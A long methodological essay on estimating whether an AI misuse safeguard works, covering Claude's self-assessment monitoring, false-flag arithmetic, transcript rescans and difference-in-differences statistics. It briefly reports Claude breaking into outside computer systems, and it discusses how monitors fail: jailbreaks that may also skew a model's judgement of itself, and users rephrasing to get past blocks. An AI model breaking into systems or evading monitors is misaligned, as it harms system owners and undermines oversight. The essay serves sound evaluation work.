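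The method takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the increase at under 2%. The report also explains why Anthropic uses self-assessment for monitoring after the fact. As a live filter, self-assessment would have lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, and blocked attackers can see which wording triggered the block and try another. Silent monitoring doesn't give them this feedback, so rephrasing should be less of a problem.

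On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is itself a prompted AI model, so these percentages measure agreement with it rather than the share of true misuse detected. If the stronger classifier finds only 70% of true misuse, self-assessment could be finding as little as 0.78 × 70%, or about 55%. Some of self-assessment's "false positives" could also be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

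Agreement between two AI systems is weakest as evidence where both might make the same mistake. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that persuades the model to help may also affect its later judgement of the conversation. If so, detection is poorest for successful jailbreaks, the cases of assisted misuse that are most important to count. However, Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify.

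Detection also improves with each new model, because the model that held the conversation also assesses it. 凤凰网 reports that in tests on four sizes of model, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. If a company upgrades the restricted tier a month before the unrestricted one, observed misuse in the restricted tier may jump just because detection improved.

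### Ten thousand false flags

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but misuse is far rarer than that. If 60 conversations in a million are harmful, 999,940 are harmless, and 1% of those is about 10,000. The table assumes that the 78% is a true detection rate and applies both percentages to the restricted tier:

| Per million conversations | Pre-period | Post-period |
|---|---|---|
| True misuse | 60 | 36 |
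| Correct flags | 47 | 28 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 10,000 |
| All flags | 10,046 | 10,028 |

Misuse has fallen by 40%, but the number of flags has fallen by less than 0.2%. Chance variation in the false flags would hide a change this small, and so would a tiny drift in the error rate. A rise from 1% to 1.01% adds 100 false flags per million, more than five times the real change. A university assigning homework on malware could cause such a rise.

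If the false-positive rate is exactly the same in both tiers and both periods, false flags nearly cancel out of a DiD in absolute rates. The running example's estimate changes from −20 to −15.4, mostly because of missed cases. False flags do not cancel in percentages, where the 25% reduction becomes about 0.15%. The percentage scale is better for handling missed cases and the absolute scale is better for handling false flags, so a company with both problems can't solve them by choosing a scale.

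Blocking classifiers produce false alarms on a similar scale. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for an earlier system, or 3,800 refusals per million requests. If true misuse were 60 per million, at least 3,740 of those refusals would be of harmless requests.

Self-assessment is still a useful way to find offenders. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team. One search found more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse by a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. An account like that stands out from a background of 1%, so counting accounts with repeated serious flags would give a cleaner outcome than counting flagged conversations. It would still miss people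 who misuse the model once, and security professionals might collect repeated false flags.

### Counting again with one method

The most direct remedy is to run one classifier over stored conversations from both tiers and both periods, ignoring the flags each tier produced at the time. The company should freeze the classifier's model, instructions and threshold before looking at any results, and should not use the classifier that does the blocking.

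Anthropic has rescanned stored conversations on this scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a filtering gap that the company could investigate only by returning to the raw transcripts. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about 9 per million exchanges, so its false-positive rate was under 0.001% even if every flag was wrong. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from attack exercises. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They could identify false alarms this way, but not misuse that Sonnet 5 had failed to flag.

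A second check can remove many false alarms. In Anthropic's newer blocking system, a lightweight classifier screens everything and a more accurate one re-examines what it flags. If the second stage wrongly confirmed one in a thousand of the 10,000 false flags per million, only 10 would remain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers cases of Claude breaking into outside computer systems, used two stages to search about 481 million internal transcripts. The first stage escalated 9.2 million to Claude, which found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts. A rescan of product tiers could miss misuse in the same way if the company stores one tier's conversations less completely.

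A frozen classifier applies the same method to both tiers, but its detection rate can still differ between them. It may detect harmful requests more easily in chat than within computer code, and it will miss more misuse as users change their wording. Where the company deletes data after 30 days, it has to score pre-period conversations before then and keep the scores. It can't rescan zero-retention conversations unless customers agree to run the classifier in their own storage and share the totals.

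Human reviewers can check the classifier's labels. They should see conversations in random order, without the tier or date. A block notice reveals the tier, however, so reviewers can be fully blinded only if they judge the user's request alone. The request is enough to identify attempted misuse, but reviewers must also read the answer to identify assisted misuse.

A simple random sample would contain too few harmful conversations to be useful, since 100,000 conversations from the restricted tier would include only about 6. Reviewers can read a larger share of the flagged conversations and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Missed misuse is much harder to find because, with the percentages above, only 13 harmful uses per million would go unflagged, and reviewers would have to read about 75,000 unflagged conversations to find one. A company could instead plant harmful test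 conversations in both tiers and measure how many its system detects, but the results would be informative only if the tests resemble what real abusers write.

Privacy rules limit who can do this reading. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own staff would have to do it, and a bank and a hospital may define misuse differently. Outside researchers often get less than the full data. When Anthropic let academic teams study summaries of grouped conversations, it withheld outputs that described how users had got around its safeguards, which an outsider would need to judge whether detection had changed. For Stanford's team, the groups Anthropic redacted or removed covered 4.28% of the conversations reviewed.

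### Correcting the counts

An analyst who knows the error rates can work backwards from the flags to the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With 10,046 flags per million, a 1% false-positive rate and 78% detection, the correction gives the correct answer of 60 per million. But if the analyst assumes a false-positive rate of 0.99%, the result is 190, and at 1.01% it is negative. The correction is useful only after a second check has removed most false alarms.

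The error rates must also come from the right tier and period. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) notes that many correction methods need known error rates or a validation sample (a set of cases with reliable labels), and that many researchers assume the rates are constant. A company can't assume that here, so it needs reliable labels from each tier before and after the safeguard. The privacy limits on human review therefore apply to the correction as well.

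Without such labels, an analyst can at least show how the estimate depends on detection. Pina-Sánchez, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of measurement error in police recorded crime rates*, offer software that does this for crime data. The user chooses a range of plausible recording rates, and a range for how strongly recording depends on the factor under study, and the program recalculates the estimate for each combination. For the running example on the percentage scale, with no false alarms and steady detection in the unrestricted tier, the same exercise gives:

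| Change in the restricted tier's detection rate | Effect on true misuse |
|---|---|
| Rises by a tenth | −32% |
| None | −25% |
| Falls by a tenth | −17% |
| Falls by a quarter | 0% |
| Falls by three-tenths | +7% |

This calculation uses only the original counts, so it needs no further access to anyone's conversations. The company then only has to argue about whether detection could plausibly have fallen by a quarter, and planted test conversations can help answer that.

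### Records from outside the company

Police reports, fraud losses and malware samples collected by security firms measure harm in the world. Users can't lower these figures by rephrasing a prompt, but the figures are incomplete. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues cite a survey of England and Wales in which victims had reported about 93% of vehicle thefts but only 15% of frauds. Victim surveys capture more crimes, but their samples are usually too small to give reliable estimates below the level of a large region, so a change of 20 harmful uses per million conversations would never show up in one.

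Some outside records also depend on the provider. If Anthropic reports 100,000 violations found by its new monitoring, the child-protection centre's total rises because detection improved, even if the amount of abuse did not change. Fraud victims seldom know whether the criminal used an AI model, let alone which tier. To assign cases to tiers, investigators would have to give the provider suspects' names or payment details and ask it to search its accounts, including the accounts of suspects who turn out to be innocent.

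## What can the period before the safeguard reveal?

A company that has counted misuse the same way over time can extend the comparison back to periods when neither tier had the safeguard. Unless users knew the safeguard was coming, it had no effect then, so any change in the gap between the tiers had another cause. The size of those earlier changes gives some idea of how far the tiers might depart from parallel trends later.

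### Building an event study

An event study plots the gap between the tiers in each period minus the gap in the last period before the safeguard. In the running example, period 0 is the pre-period used so far, and period 1 is the post-period. Suppose the company also has data from the three periods before period 0.

| Period | Restricted tier | Unrestricted tier | Gap | Change since previous period | Event-study estimate |
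|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 57 | 19 | 38 | | −2 |
| −2 | 67 | 21 | 46 | +8 | +6 |
| −1 | 64 | 21 | 43 | −3 | +3 |
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 40 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 36 | 16 | 20 | −20 | −20 |

A regression gives the same estimates if it has a constant for each tier, a constant for each period, and an interaction term for every period except period 0.

The estimate for period 1 is the DiD estimate of −20. If the two tiers had parallel trends beforehand, the estimates for periods −3 to −1 should differ from zero only by chance. Estimates for any later periods would show whether the effect faded as users found workarounds. The estimate for period 0 is zero by construction, but a chance error in that period's gap shifts all the other points on the plot. If all the earlier points lie well below zero, misuse in the restricted tier probably spiked just before the safeguard, and regression to the mean is likely.

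Some software draws the plot misleadingly. Roth's *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) describes a popular method that, by default, plots the change since the previous period before the intervention, but the change since the baseline afterwards. Suppose the gap shrinks by 8 in every period and the safeguard does nothing. A plot that measures every period against the baseline is a straight line through +24, +16, +8, 0, −8, −16 and −24. The default plot shows −8, −8, −8 before the start date and −8, −16, −24 after it, so a steady drift looks like an effect that begins with the safeguard and keeps growing.

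### Why a parallel past is not proof

If the gap between the tiers stayed stable through several news stories and model updates, the same causes probably drive misuse in both. *In Defense of the Pre-Test* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) uses this reasoning to justify looking at earlier trends. But earlier data can't show how much misuse the restricted tier would have had after the start date without the safeguard.

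Passing a test of earlier trends is neither necessary nor sufficient for DiD to equal the effect, as *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) shows formally. The tiers may move together for a year and then, for some unrelated reason, separate in the week the safeguard starts. Or a student discount may widen the gap in period −2 and end before period 0, so that the earlier trends differ even though the later ones would have been parallel without the safeguard.

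### Why a drift can pass the test

Besides inspecting the plot, researchers often test whether the estimates from before the safeguard differ significantly from zero. Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, criticises this practice because the tests often miss trends that matter, and because keeping only the results that pass can make the remaining bias worse.

Suppose the gap shrinks by 4 per million every period for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Each event-study estimate has a standard error of 9, roughly what chance alone would produce with 2 million conversations per tier. At the usual 5% level, a test comparing period −1 with period 0 requires a difference of at least 1.96 × 9 = 17.6. With this drift, the test would find a significant difference only about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no drift. Yet the drift would account for 4 of the 20 harmful uses per million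 that the safeguard seems to prevent.

If the drift is steady, a longer history makes it easier to detect. Between periods −3 and 0 the gap would shrink by 12, which the same test would detect about 27% of the time. Over ten periods it would shrink by 40, which the test would almost always detect. A post on the World Bank's blog Development Impact favours long pre-periods partly because they give a difference in trends more time to emerge. Roth adds, however, that old data can be irrelevant, such as data from before 2019 in a study of COVID-19 cases. Data on misuse of a model that the company has since retired may be similarly uninformative.

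Roth found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018, and had the data and results needed to re-analyse 12. None of the 12 discussed how large an earlier trend its data could rule out. For each, Roth calculated the steady trend that the usual test would detect 80% of the time. The bias from such a trend was often about as large as the paper's estimated effect, and sometimes larger. In the most extreme case, a trend that the test would miss half the time reduced a 95% confidence interval's chance of containing the true effect to 24%.

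The criticism about selection is that a pre-trend test can favour data that give the wrong estimate. Suppose the true gaps between the tiers in periods −1, 0 and 1 are 44, 40 and 36, and the safeguard does nothing. If chance raises the measured gap in period 0 to 44, the tiers seem parallel before the safeguard and the gap then falls by 8, twice the real drift. If chance lowers it to 36, the gap falls by 8 before the safeguard and doesn't change afterwards, which gives the correct estimate of zero. The test is more likely to reject the data in the second case.

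The distortion grows with the drift. With a standard error of 9, the test misses a drift of 17.6 per period about half the time. If every period's gap has an independent error of the same size, the false effect averages −17.6 across all samples and about −21 among the samples that pass. Roth proves that the bias is worse among samples that pass whenever the estimates are equally noisy and the difference in trends keeps moving in one direction. In most of the re-analysed papers, the bias was worse among samples that passed, and in one it more than doubled for the first period after the intervention.

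Passing the test can still reduce the risk of a false finding. In simulations with no true effect, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports false positives in 72% of all samples and 25% of those that passed, compared with the method's nominal rate of 5%. Roth found that, for drifts the test would catch half the time, passing cut the rate of false findings from 49% to 28% in one re-analysed paper but raised it from 49% to 75% in another. Roth concludes that publishing only studies that pass could raise or lower the average bias in published work. This rule helps least when most studies are biased or the tests have little power.

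Equivalence tests reverse the burden of proof, so the analyst must show that earlier differences in trends were negligible. In the simplest version, the 90% confidence interval for the drift must lie within a limit chosen in advance. With a standard error of 9, that interval extends about 15 either side of the estimate, so even a measured drift of zero could not establish that the true drift was smaller than 8. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applies such tests to the Buenos Aires data on police guards and car thefts. The results cast doubt on the original finding, because differences in trends too small for the traditional tests to detect could have produced it.

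### Allowing for a violation of a given size

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the test with a sensitivity analysis. They assume a limit on how badly parallel trends could fail, then calculate which effects remain possible. In the first period after the safeguard starts,

effect = DiD − violation

where the violation is the amount by which the gap would have changed without the safeguard.

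Under the relative-magnitude restriction, the violation can be at most M̄ ("M-bar") times the largest change in the gap from one earlier period to the next. In the running example, that change was 8. With M̄ = 1, the violation lies between −8 and +8, so the effect lies between −28 and −12, and every value in that range is a reduction in misuse. At M̄ = 2.5, the range reaches zero, because a violation of −20 would explain the whole estimate. Rambachan and Roth call this value of M̄ the breakdown value and recommend reporting it.

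The limit applies to each period's change, so the uncertainty grows with each period. If the gap were still 20 in period 2, the total violation could be as large as 16 with M̄ = 1. The effect in that period would lie between −36 and −4, and the breakdown value would be only 1.25.

The smoothness restriction is meant for slow trends, such as a gradual shift of hobbyists from one tier to the other. It lets the gap keep changing, but the change in each period can differ from the change in the previous period by at most M. Setting M to zero extends the earlier trend in a straight line. The table compares the original history with an alternative in which the gap shrank steadily.

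| | Original history | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in periods −3 to 0 | 38, 46, 43, 40 | 64, 56, 48, 40 |
| Largest earlier change | 8 | 8 |
| Effect with M̄ = 1 | −28 to −12 | −28 to −12 |
| Smallest M consistent with the history | 11 | 0 |
| Effect with that M | −28 to −6 | −12 |

With the steady drift, the gap would have shrunk by another 8 without the safeguard, leaving an effect of −12. The relative-magnitude range is too wide here because it includes the possibility that the drift suddenly reversed. Smoothness is a poor assumption for the original history, where the change in the gap went from +8 to −3 in a single period. Rambachan and Roth recommend relative magnitudes when the likely cause of a violation is a sudden shock, and smoothness when it is a long-run trend. Misuse often responds to new jailbreaks and news stories, so relative magnitudes will usually be the better choice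 for safeguards.

All these ranges leave out sampling error. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals allow for it in both the estimated effect and the earlier changes. With a standard error of 9, such an interval would include zero at M̄ = 1. Noisy earlier data widen these intervals but make a traditional pre-trend test easier to pass.

Their software, *HonestDiD*, includes an example that estimates the effect of the 2014 Medicaid expansion on the share of low-income childless adults with health insurance. With M̄ = 1, the 95% interval for the first-year effect runs from 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The interval first includes zero at about M̄ = 2. Under the smoothness restriction, the result stops being significant at some value of M between 2 and 3 percentage points.

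Rambachan and Roth's method always produces a range, however badly the earlier trends diverged. Mikhaeil and Harshaw think that analysts should sometimes report no range at all. They would set an acceptable level of earlier violation in advance and test whether the observed violation falls below it. If it does, they assume that the later violation is no worse than the earlier ones and report an interval that is valid given that the data passed the test. Otherwise, they report no interval. In their re-analysis of a Vietnamese reform that abolished district councils, they gave intervals for education programmes and tap water but none for agricultural centres, where the earlier trends were far from parallel.

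It seems right for a company to stop when it finds that its tiers respond to different causes, because past changes then do little to predict the next one. The company also needs to justify the level it considers acceptable, because if it picks that level after seeing that the largest change was 8, it will be tempted to choose 10.

### When users know the safeguard is coming

If a company announces a restriction in advance, some abusers may rush to finish their work while others leave early. The usual assumption of no anticipation is that misuse before the start date does not depend on whether the safeguard begins later. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that, taken literally, this is always true because the future cannot affect the past. Researchers are worried that the decision to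 introduce the safeguard, or the announcement of that decision, changes behaviour. Piccininni and colleagues therefore restate the assumption to require that the plan has no effect, on average, on pre-period outcomes in the group it covers.

They also derive what happens when that assumption fails:

DiD = effect on the restricted tier − anticipation effect

The anticipation effect is the amount by which the plan changed misuse in the restricted tier before the safeguard began. Suppose a rush raised the rate in period 0 from 54 to 60. The anticipation effect is then +6, so the true effect is −20 + 6 = −14. If early departures instead lowered the rate from 66 to 60, the anticipation effect is −6 and the true effect is −26.

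The formula is valid only if the company carries out every plan it makes, misuse in the two tiers would have followed parallel trends without the plan, and the plan affects later misuse only through the safeguard. A rush can easily break the last condition. A fraudster who generates a year's supply of phishing emails before the deadline has less reason to return afterwards, even if the company never switches the classifier on.

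Baker and colleagues suggest dating the intervention from its announcement. Piccininni and colleagues explain that the analyst then estimates the effect of deciding on the policy, which can differ from the effect of running it. A company choosing whether to announce and introduce a restriction may well want the effect of the decision, but an engineer comparing two classifiers needs the effect of running them.

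Event studies cannot separate anticipation from an ordinary difference in trends. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, shows that any change in the gap before the start date is the sum of the two. In one version of the example, the gap was 34 in period −1. After the company announced the classifier, the gap rose to 40 in period 0 and fell to 20 in period 1. The rise of 6 could be a rush, an unrelated shock, or both.

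Fenaroli's method varies the two explanations for the rise together. The table assumes that the later violation of parallel trends is no larger than the part of the rise that anticipation does not explain.

| Rise due to anticipation | Rise due to other causes | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −26 to −14 |
| 3 | 3 | −20 to −14 |
| 6 | 0 | −14 |

Admitting some anticipation can therefore narrow the range, because less of the earlier change remains as evidence of diverging trends.

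Dropping the announcement window means using period −1 as the baseline instead of period 0, which gives 20 − 34 = −14. This estimate is correct if the whole rise was anticipation and the tiers would otherwise have stayed parallel from period −1 to period 1. This works best when the company knows when users heard the news and the window is short. Over a long window, the tiers have more time to diverge for other reasons, and if the news leaked, the new baseline also includes anticipation. Changing the baseline also doesn't correct for the fraudster who stocked up.

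Data from before the announcement can narrow the possibilities further, because nobody was yet reacting to the plan. If the gap had never changed by more than 2 in those periods, then under Fenaroli's benchmark, anticipation would have contributed between 4 and 8 to the rise. Its contribution can exceed 6 if other causes were reducing the gap. If we also allow a later violation of up to 2, the effect is between −18 and −10.

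Fenaroli applies the benchmark to Medicare Part D, which added prescription drugs to the US public health insurance programme for older people. The law passed in December 2003 and coverage began in January 2006, so people could delay buying drugs until the programme would pay. These delays lowered the baseline and exaggerated the increase in drug spending in 2006. The finding that spending rose has a breakdown value of 1.97 without allowing for anticipation, and between about 1 and 1.6 with anticipation calibrated from the years before the announcement.

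### Events on the same date

Suppose the unrestricted tier is the paid one, and the company releases a stronger model to paying users on the day it switches on the classifier for everyone else. The stronger model answers more harmful requests, which raises the unrestricted tier's misuse rate by 6 per million. Without the release, that rate would have fallen from 20 to 10 instead of 16, and DiD would have been −24 − (−10) = −14. The estimate of −20 therefore overstates the classifier's reduction in misuse by 6 per million. Data from earlier periods can't reveal this error because they would look the same with or without the release.

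Sensitivity analysis covers this event only if its effect is within the assumed limit. Past releases can help set that limit, so the pre-period should include an earlier occasion when paying users received a new model first. If the company also knows whether the release raised or lowered misuse, it can add what Rambachan and Roth call a sign restriction. Here, the release can only make the violation negative. If the release was the only source of a violation, and the violation was no larger than 8 in magnitude, the safeguard's effect lies between −20 and −12 instead of between −28 and −12.

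Some events have no precedent in the earlier data. Fenaroli also examines New York City's school funding reform, under which schools began receiving money in 2007. Assuming no anticipation, the conclusion that the reform did not cause a large loss of nearby private schools has a breakdown value of about 1.3. But the financial crisis followed the reform and may have affected neighbourhoods differently, so a violation larger than any earlier one is plausible.

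### Placebo outcomes and false start dates

A placebo outcome is one that the safeguard should not affect but that another event at the same time probably would. If the classifier blocks only requests about cyberattacks, the company could run the same DiD on requests for harassing messages. An estimate near zero is reassuring. If harassment rose by 3 per million more in the paid tier than in the other tier, the stronger model is a likely explanation, and it probably affected cyber misuse too. A placebo outcome counted by the same monitoring system can also reveal a change in detection, such as new reviewers in one tier.

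Good placebo outcomes are hard to find. The number of harmless conversations is a poor choice because overblocking can reduce it. Harassment may also fall if the company bans cyber offenders who also harass people. A model that is much better at hacking may be no better at writing insults, so a harassment placebo would miss the event. A noisy placebo can also miss the event, just as a pre-trend test can miss a drift.

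*Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design* (Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro, 2019) uses a related variable both to check the estimate and to correct it. The variable must be related to the policy only through the hidden factor that biases the comparison. Suppose harassment meets that condition, and earlier model releases raised cyber misuse twice as much as they raised harassment. The extra 3 per million in harassment would then imply an extra 6 in cyber misuse, and correcting for that would change the estimate from −20 to −14. Subtracting the harassment estimate without rescaling it, as a triple difference does, would give −17.

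To test a false start date, the analyst pretends that the safeguard began earlier and repeats the calculation with data from before the real start. In the original history, the three possible false dates give estimates of +8, −3 and −3, all much smaller in size than the real date's −20. Three false dates are too few for a convincing test, because even if the safeguard did nothing, the real date would have a one-in-four chance of producing the largest of the four estimates. The company would need 19 false dates to reduce that chance to 5%.

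False start dates are most useful for detecting the effects of events that recur. If the safeguard started in June, testing the same date a year earlier can show whether the gap also shrank when students left for that summer. Testing the dates of past model releases can show how a staggered release affects the gap. A one-off event on the real start date will not affect these estimates, so the company should also check its records of launches, price changes and policy updates for that week.

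## How precise can an estimate from only two tiers be?

Even an unbiased comparison of tiers gives an uncertain estimate, because the number of harmful uses varies by chance. The running example has 8 million conversations but only 264 harmful uses. The precision of its estimate depends on whether those harmful uses are independent and on how much misuse rises or falls across a whole tier at once.

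### If every incident were independent

When incidents are independent, their number in a period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The analyst can therefore use each count as an estimate of its own variance. The rates are the counts divided by 2, because each tier has 2 million conversations per period, so the variances are divided by 2². Chance errors accumulate whether the analyst adds or subtracts the rates, so

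variance of DiD = (120 + 72 + 40 + 32) / 2² = 66

The standard error is the square root of 66, or about 8.1. The 95% confidence interval is −20 ± 1.96 × 8.1, which runs from about −36 to −4 and excludes zero.

The evidence is weaker on the percentage scale. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/120 + 1/72 + 1/40 + 1/32), or 0.28, and the interval around the 25% reduction runs from a 57% reduction to a 30% increase. The percentage counterfactual of 48 is three times the unrestricted tier's observed rate of 16, so any chance error in that rate is three times as large in the counterfactual.

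### When a few accounts cause most of the misuse

Harmful uses are rarely independent. Someone who gets one phishing email out of a model is likely to ask for more, so incidents arrive in batches. Counts then vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. If offenders act independently of one another, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

sum of each account's squared count / total count

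Suppose one account made 33 of the 120 harmful uses in the restricted tier's pre-period, and 87 other accounts made one each. This multiplies the variance of that count by (33² + 87) / 120, or about 10. If all four counts have ten times the variance, the standard error rises to about 26 and the interval runs from roughly −70 to +30, so the safeguard could have eliminated misuse or increased it by half.

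The timing of that one account could reverse the result. If it had started a period later, the restricted tier's counts would have been 87 and 105 instead of 120 and 72, and the DiD estimate would have been +13.

Real abuse can be much more concentrated. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, ten authors produced 141,258 toxic, manipulative or malicious items, 20.5% of the total, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). Those ten authors alone would multiply the variance by about 2,900, because they averaged more than 14,000 items each. If ten accounts produced the same share of only 120 incidents, they would have two or three each and would raise the variance by only about 30%. Prolific posters were also responsible for much of the image abuse on X in data from January 7, 2026, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d*.

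An analyst can allow for batches by treating each account, instead of each conversation, as the independent unit. The standard error will still be too small if one person runs many accounts.

### When a shock hits a whole tier

Some events change the behaviour of everyone in a tier. When Elon Musk posted a bikini picture of himself, for example, the daily output of images from X's chatbot, Grok, jumped to almost 600,000, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. If a tier shock is any such movement that the other tier does not share, then

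DiD = effect + (change in restricted tier's shock − change in unrestricted tier's shock) + chance variation between accounts

Adding more conversations shrinks only the last term. The table assumes that incidents are independent and that each tier has a separate shock in each period, with a standard deviation of 5 per million.

| Conversations per tier and period | Standard error without tier shocks | Standard error with tier shocks |
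|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 million | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| 200 million | 0.8 | 10.0 |

These shocks would account for less than a millionth of the variation between individual conversations, but with 2 million conversations they multiply the variance of the estimate by 2.5. *Correcting a Significance Test for Clustering* gives a correction based on the shocks' share of the variation, which is called the intraclass correlation. If this correlation is 0, the correction changes nothing, and if it is 1, the corrected test is the same as one that uses only the group averages.

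Ignoring such shocks produces many false findings. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) invented laws, assigned them at random to half of the US states, and estimated their effect on the wages of about 540,000 women. They found a significant effect 67.5% of the time, when the rate should have been about 5%.

With only two tiers, the analyst cannot estimate how large the shocks are. A shock that lowered misuse in the restricted tier by 20 per million would produce the same four rates as a safeguard with that effect. The analyst can only treat the shock as a violation of parallel trends and assume a limit on its size, as in the sensitivity analysis described earlier.

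### Why clustered standard errors fail

The usual remedy for correlated data is to cluster the standard errors. The analyst sorts the data into groups, called clusters, and allows any pattern of correlation within each one. The formula adds up the regression's errors in each cluster and uses the size of these totals to calculate the estimate's uncertainty.

Clustering standard errors by tier requires many tiers both with and without the safeguard. When only one tier has the safeguard, the regression fits that tier's change exactly and leaves no residual, so the standard error includes no noise from that tier. With only one tier in each group, this happens to both tiers and the computed standard error is zero.

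Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, measure the problem in a simulation with 100 comparison groups. With one treated group, the true variance was about 99 times the estimated variance, and a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 84%. With five treated groups, the rate was still 15%. They advise researchers with one treated group not to report clustered standard errors. MacKinnon and Webb (2020) note that the wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates new data by randomly reweighting the regression's errors, can produce far too many or far too few false positives when few clusters are treated.

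### Using other groups to measure the noise

Donald and Lang (2007), in *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data*, propose methods for a small number of groups. In a simple version, the analyst reduces each group to its average change and compares those changes using a t-distribution, which gives wider intervals when there are few groups. The degrees of freedom equal the number of groups minus two, so two tiers leave none. If the changes in the comparison groups have a standard deviation of 6 per million, the 95% intervals are:

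| Comparison groups | Margin either side of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be calculated |
| 2 | 93 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 13 |

An estimate of −20 would need at least five comparison groups to be significant. Adding more groups never brings the margin below about 12, because the restricted tier's own shock remains. The method assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every group.

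Conley and Taber's 2011 paper, *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, does not assume normality. Its method uses the comparison groups' changes to estimate how much a group changes without the intervention, then checks whether the treated group's change is unusual in comparison. In the paper's example, a study of state scholarship programmes, the estimate was about 0.08, and 90% of the comparison groups' deviations lay between −0.11 and 0.09. The 90% interval for the effect was therefore −0.01 to 0.19, which includes zero.

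The standard version needs many comparison groups whose shocks have the same distribution as the treated group's. A free chat application and a business contract may not meet that condition, and small tiers usually have noisier rates than large ones. Alvarez and colleagues describe a refinement that rescales the noise by group size. Another test, by Andreas Hagemann, lets the analyst assume a limit on how much noisier the treated group could be. If the treated group's standard deviation is at most twice that of every comparison group but one, a one-sided test at the 2.5% level needs at least 14 comparison groups, according to *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025).

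The p-values in the deepfake study come from placebo inference, in which the analyst pretends that each other group received the safeguard and ranks the real estimate among the results. With N groups, one of which really received the safeguard, the p-value cannot be below 1/N, even if the real estimate is the most extreme. If the company pretends that its unrestricted tier had the classifier, DiD is +20. A one-sided test of the real −20 therefore gives a p-value of 1/2, and a two-sided test gives 1 because the two estimates are equal in size. A p-value below 5% requires at least 20 comparison groups. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could get p-values below 5% on two deepfake forums because the forums had 32 and 68 sections.

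The ranking gives a valid p-value if the company chose the restricted group at random, or if all the groups would have had similar shocks. If the company restricts a tier because it is the most abused, the choice is not random, and the groups may not have had similar shocks.

### More periods, more groups or a different outcome

With weekly data, the company can use many earlier weeks as false start dates. Alvarez and colleagues explain that methods of this kind allow some tiers to be noisier than others but typically need a long pre-period. These methods also assume that shocks have the same distribution throughout and fade reasonably quickly.

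Shocks often persist. In Bertrand and colleagues' wage data, the correlation between a state's shocks was 0.51 for consecutive years and 0.33 for years three apart. Because of this persistence, 44% of the fictitious laws appeared to have statistically significant effects, even after the researchers allowed for a separate shock to each state in each year. If half of each shock carries over to the next period, 30 periods contain about as much information as ten independent ones. Averaging each state's data into one figure before the law and one after worked well with as few as ten states. With two tiers, the same averaging gives only the original four rates.

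Adding more groups can also help. Conley and Taber point out that Card and Krueger could have compared New Jersey with many states instead of only Pennsylvania. An AI company may not have 20 tiers, but it probably operates in more than 20 countries. It would have to vary the safeguard between countries. If it switched on the classifier everywhere at once, splitting the restricted tier's data by country would do little good, because a shock to the tier would affect every country. If it instead chose five of ten countries by lottery to receive the safeguard, there would be 252 possible draws, and a one-sided placebo test could give a p-value as low as 0.4%. The countries would still need to have little effect on one another, which is doubtful if blocked users can use a VPN to appear to be in another country.

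Counting offending accounts instead of harmful uses reduces the noise from prolific abusers. In the example with one heavy user, the restricted tier had 120 harmful uses by 88 accounts. The standard deviation is about 29% of the average for the number of uses, but only 11% for the number of accounts. However, the number of accounts stays the same if the heavy user goes from 33 harmful uses to 5, and a person with ten accounts is counted ten times. Counting accounts also doesn't reduce the noise from shocks to the whole tier.

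### What a null result can mean

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If the true effect is −20 and incidents are independent, the running example has power of about 69%. With ten times the variance, power falls to about 12%. Even a classifier that stopped all misuse in the restricted tier would fail to produce a significant result more than a quarter of the time.

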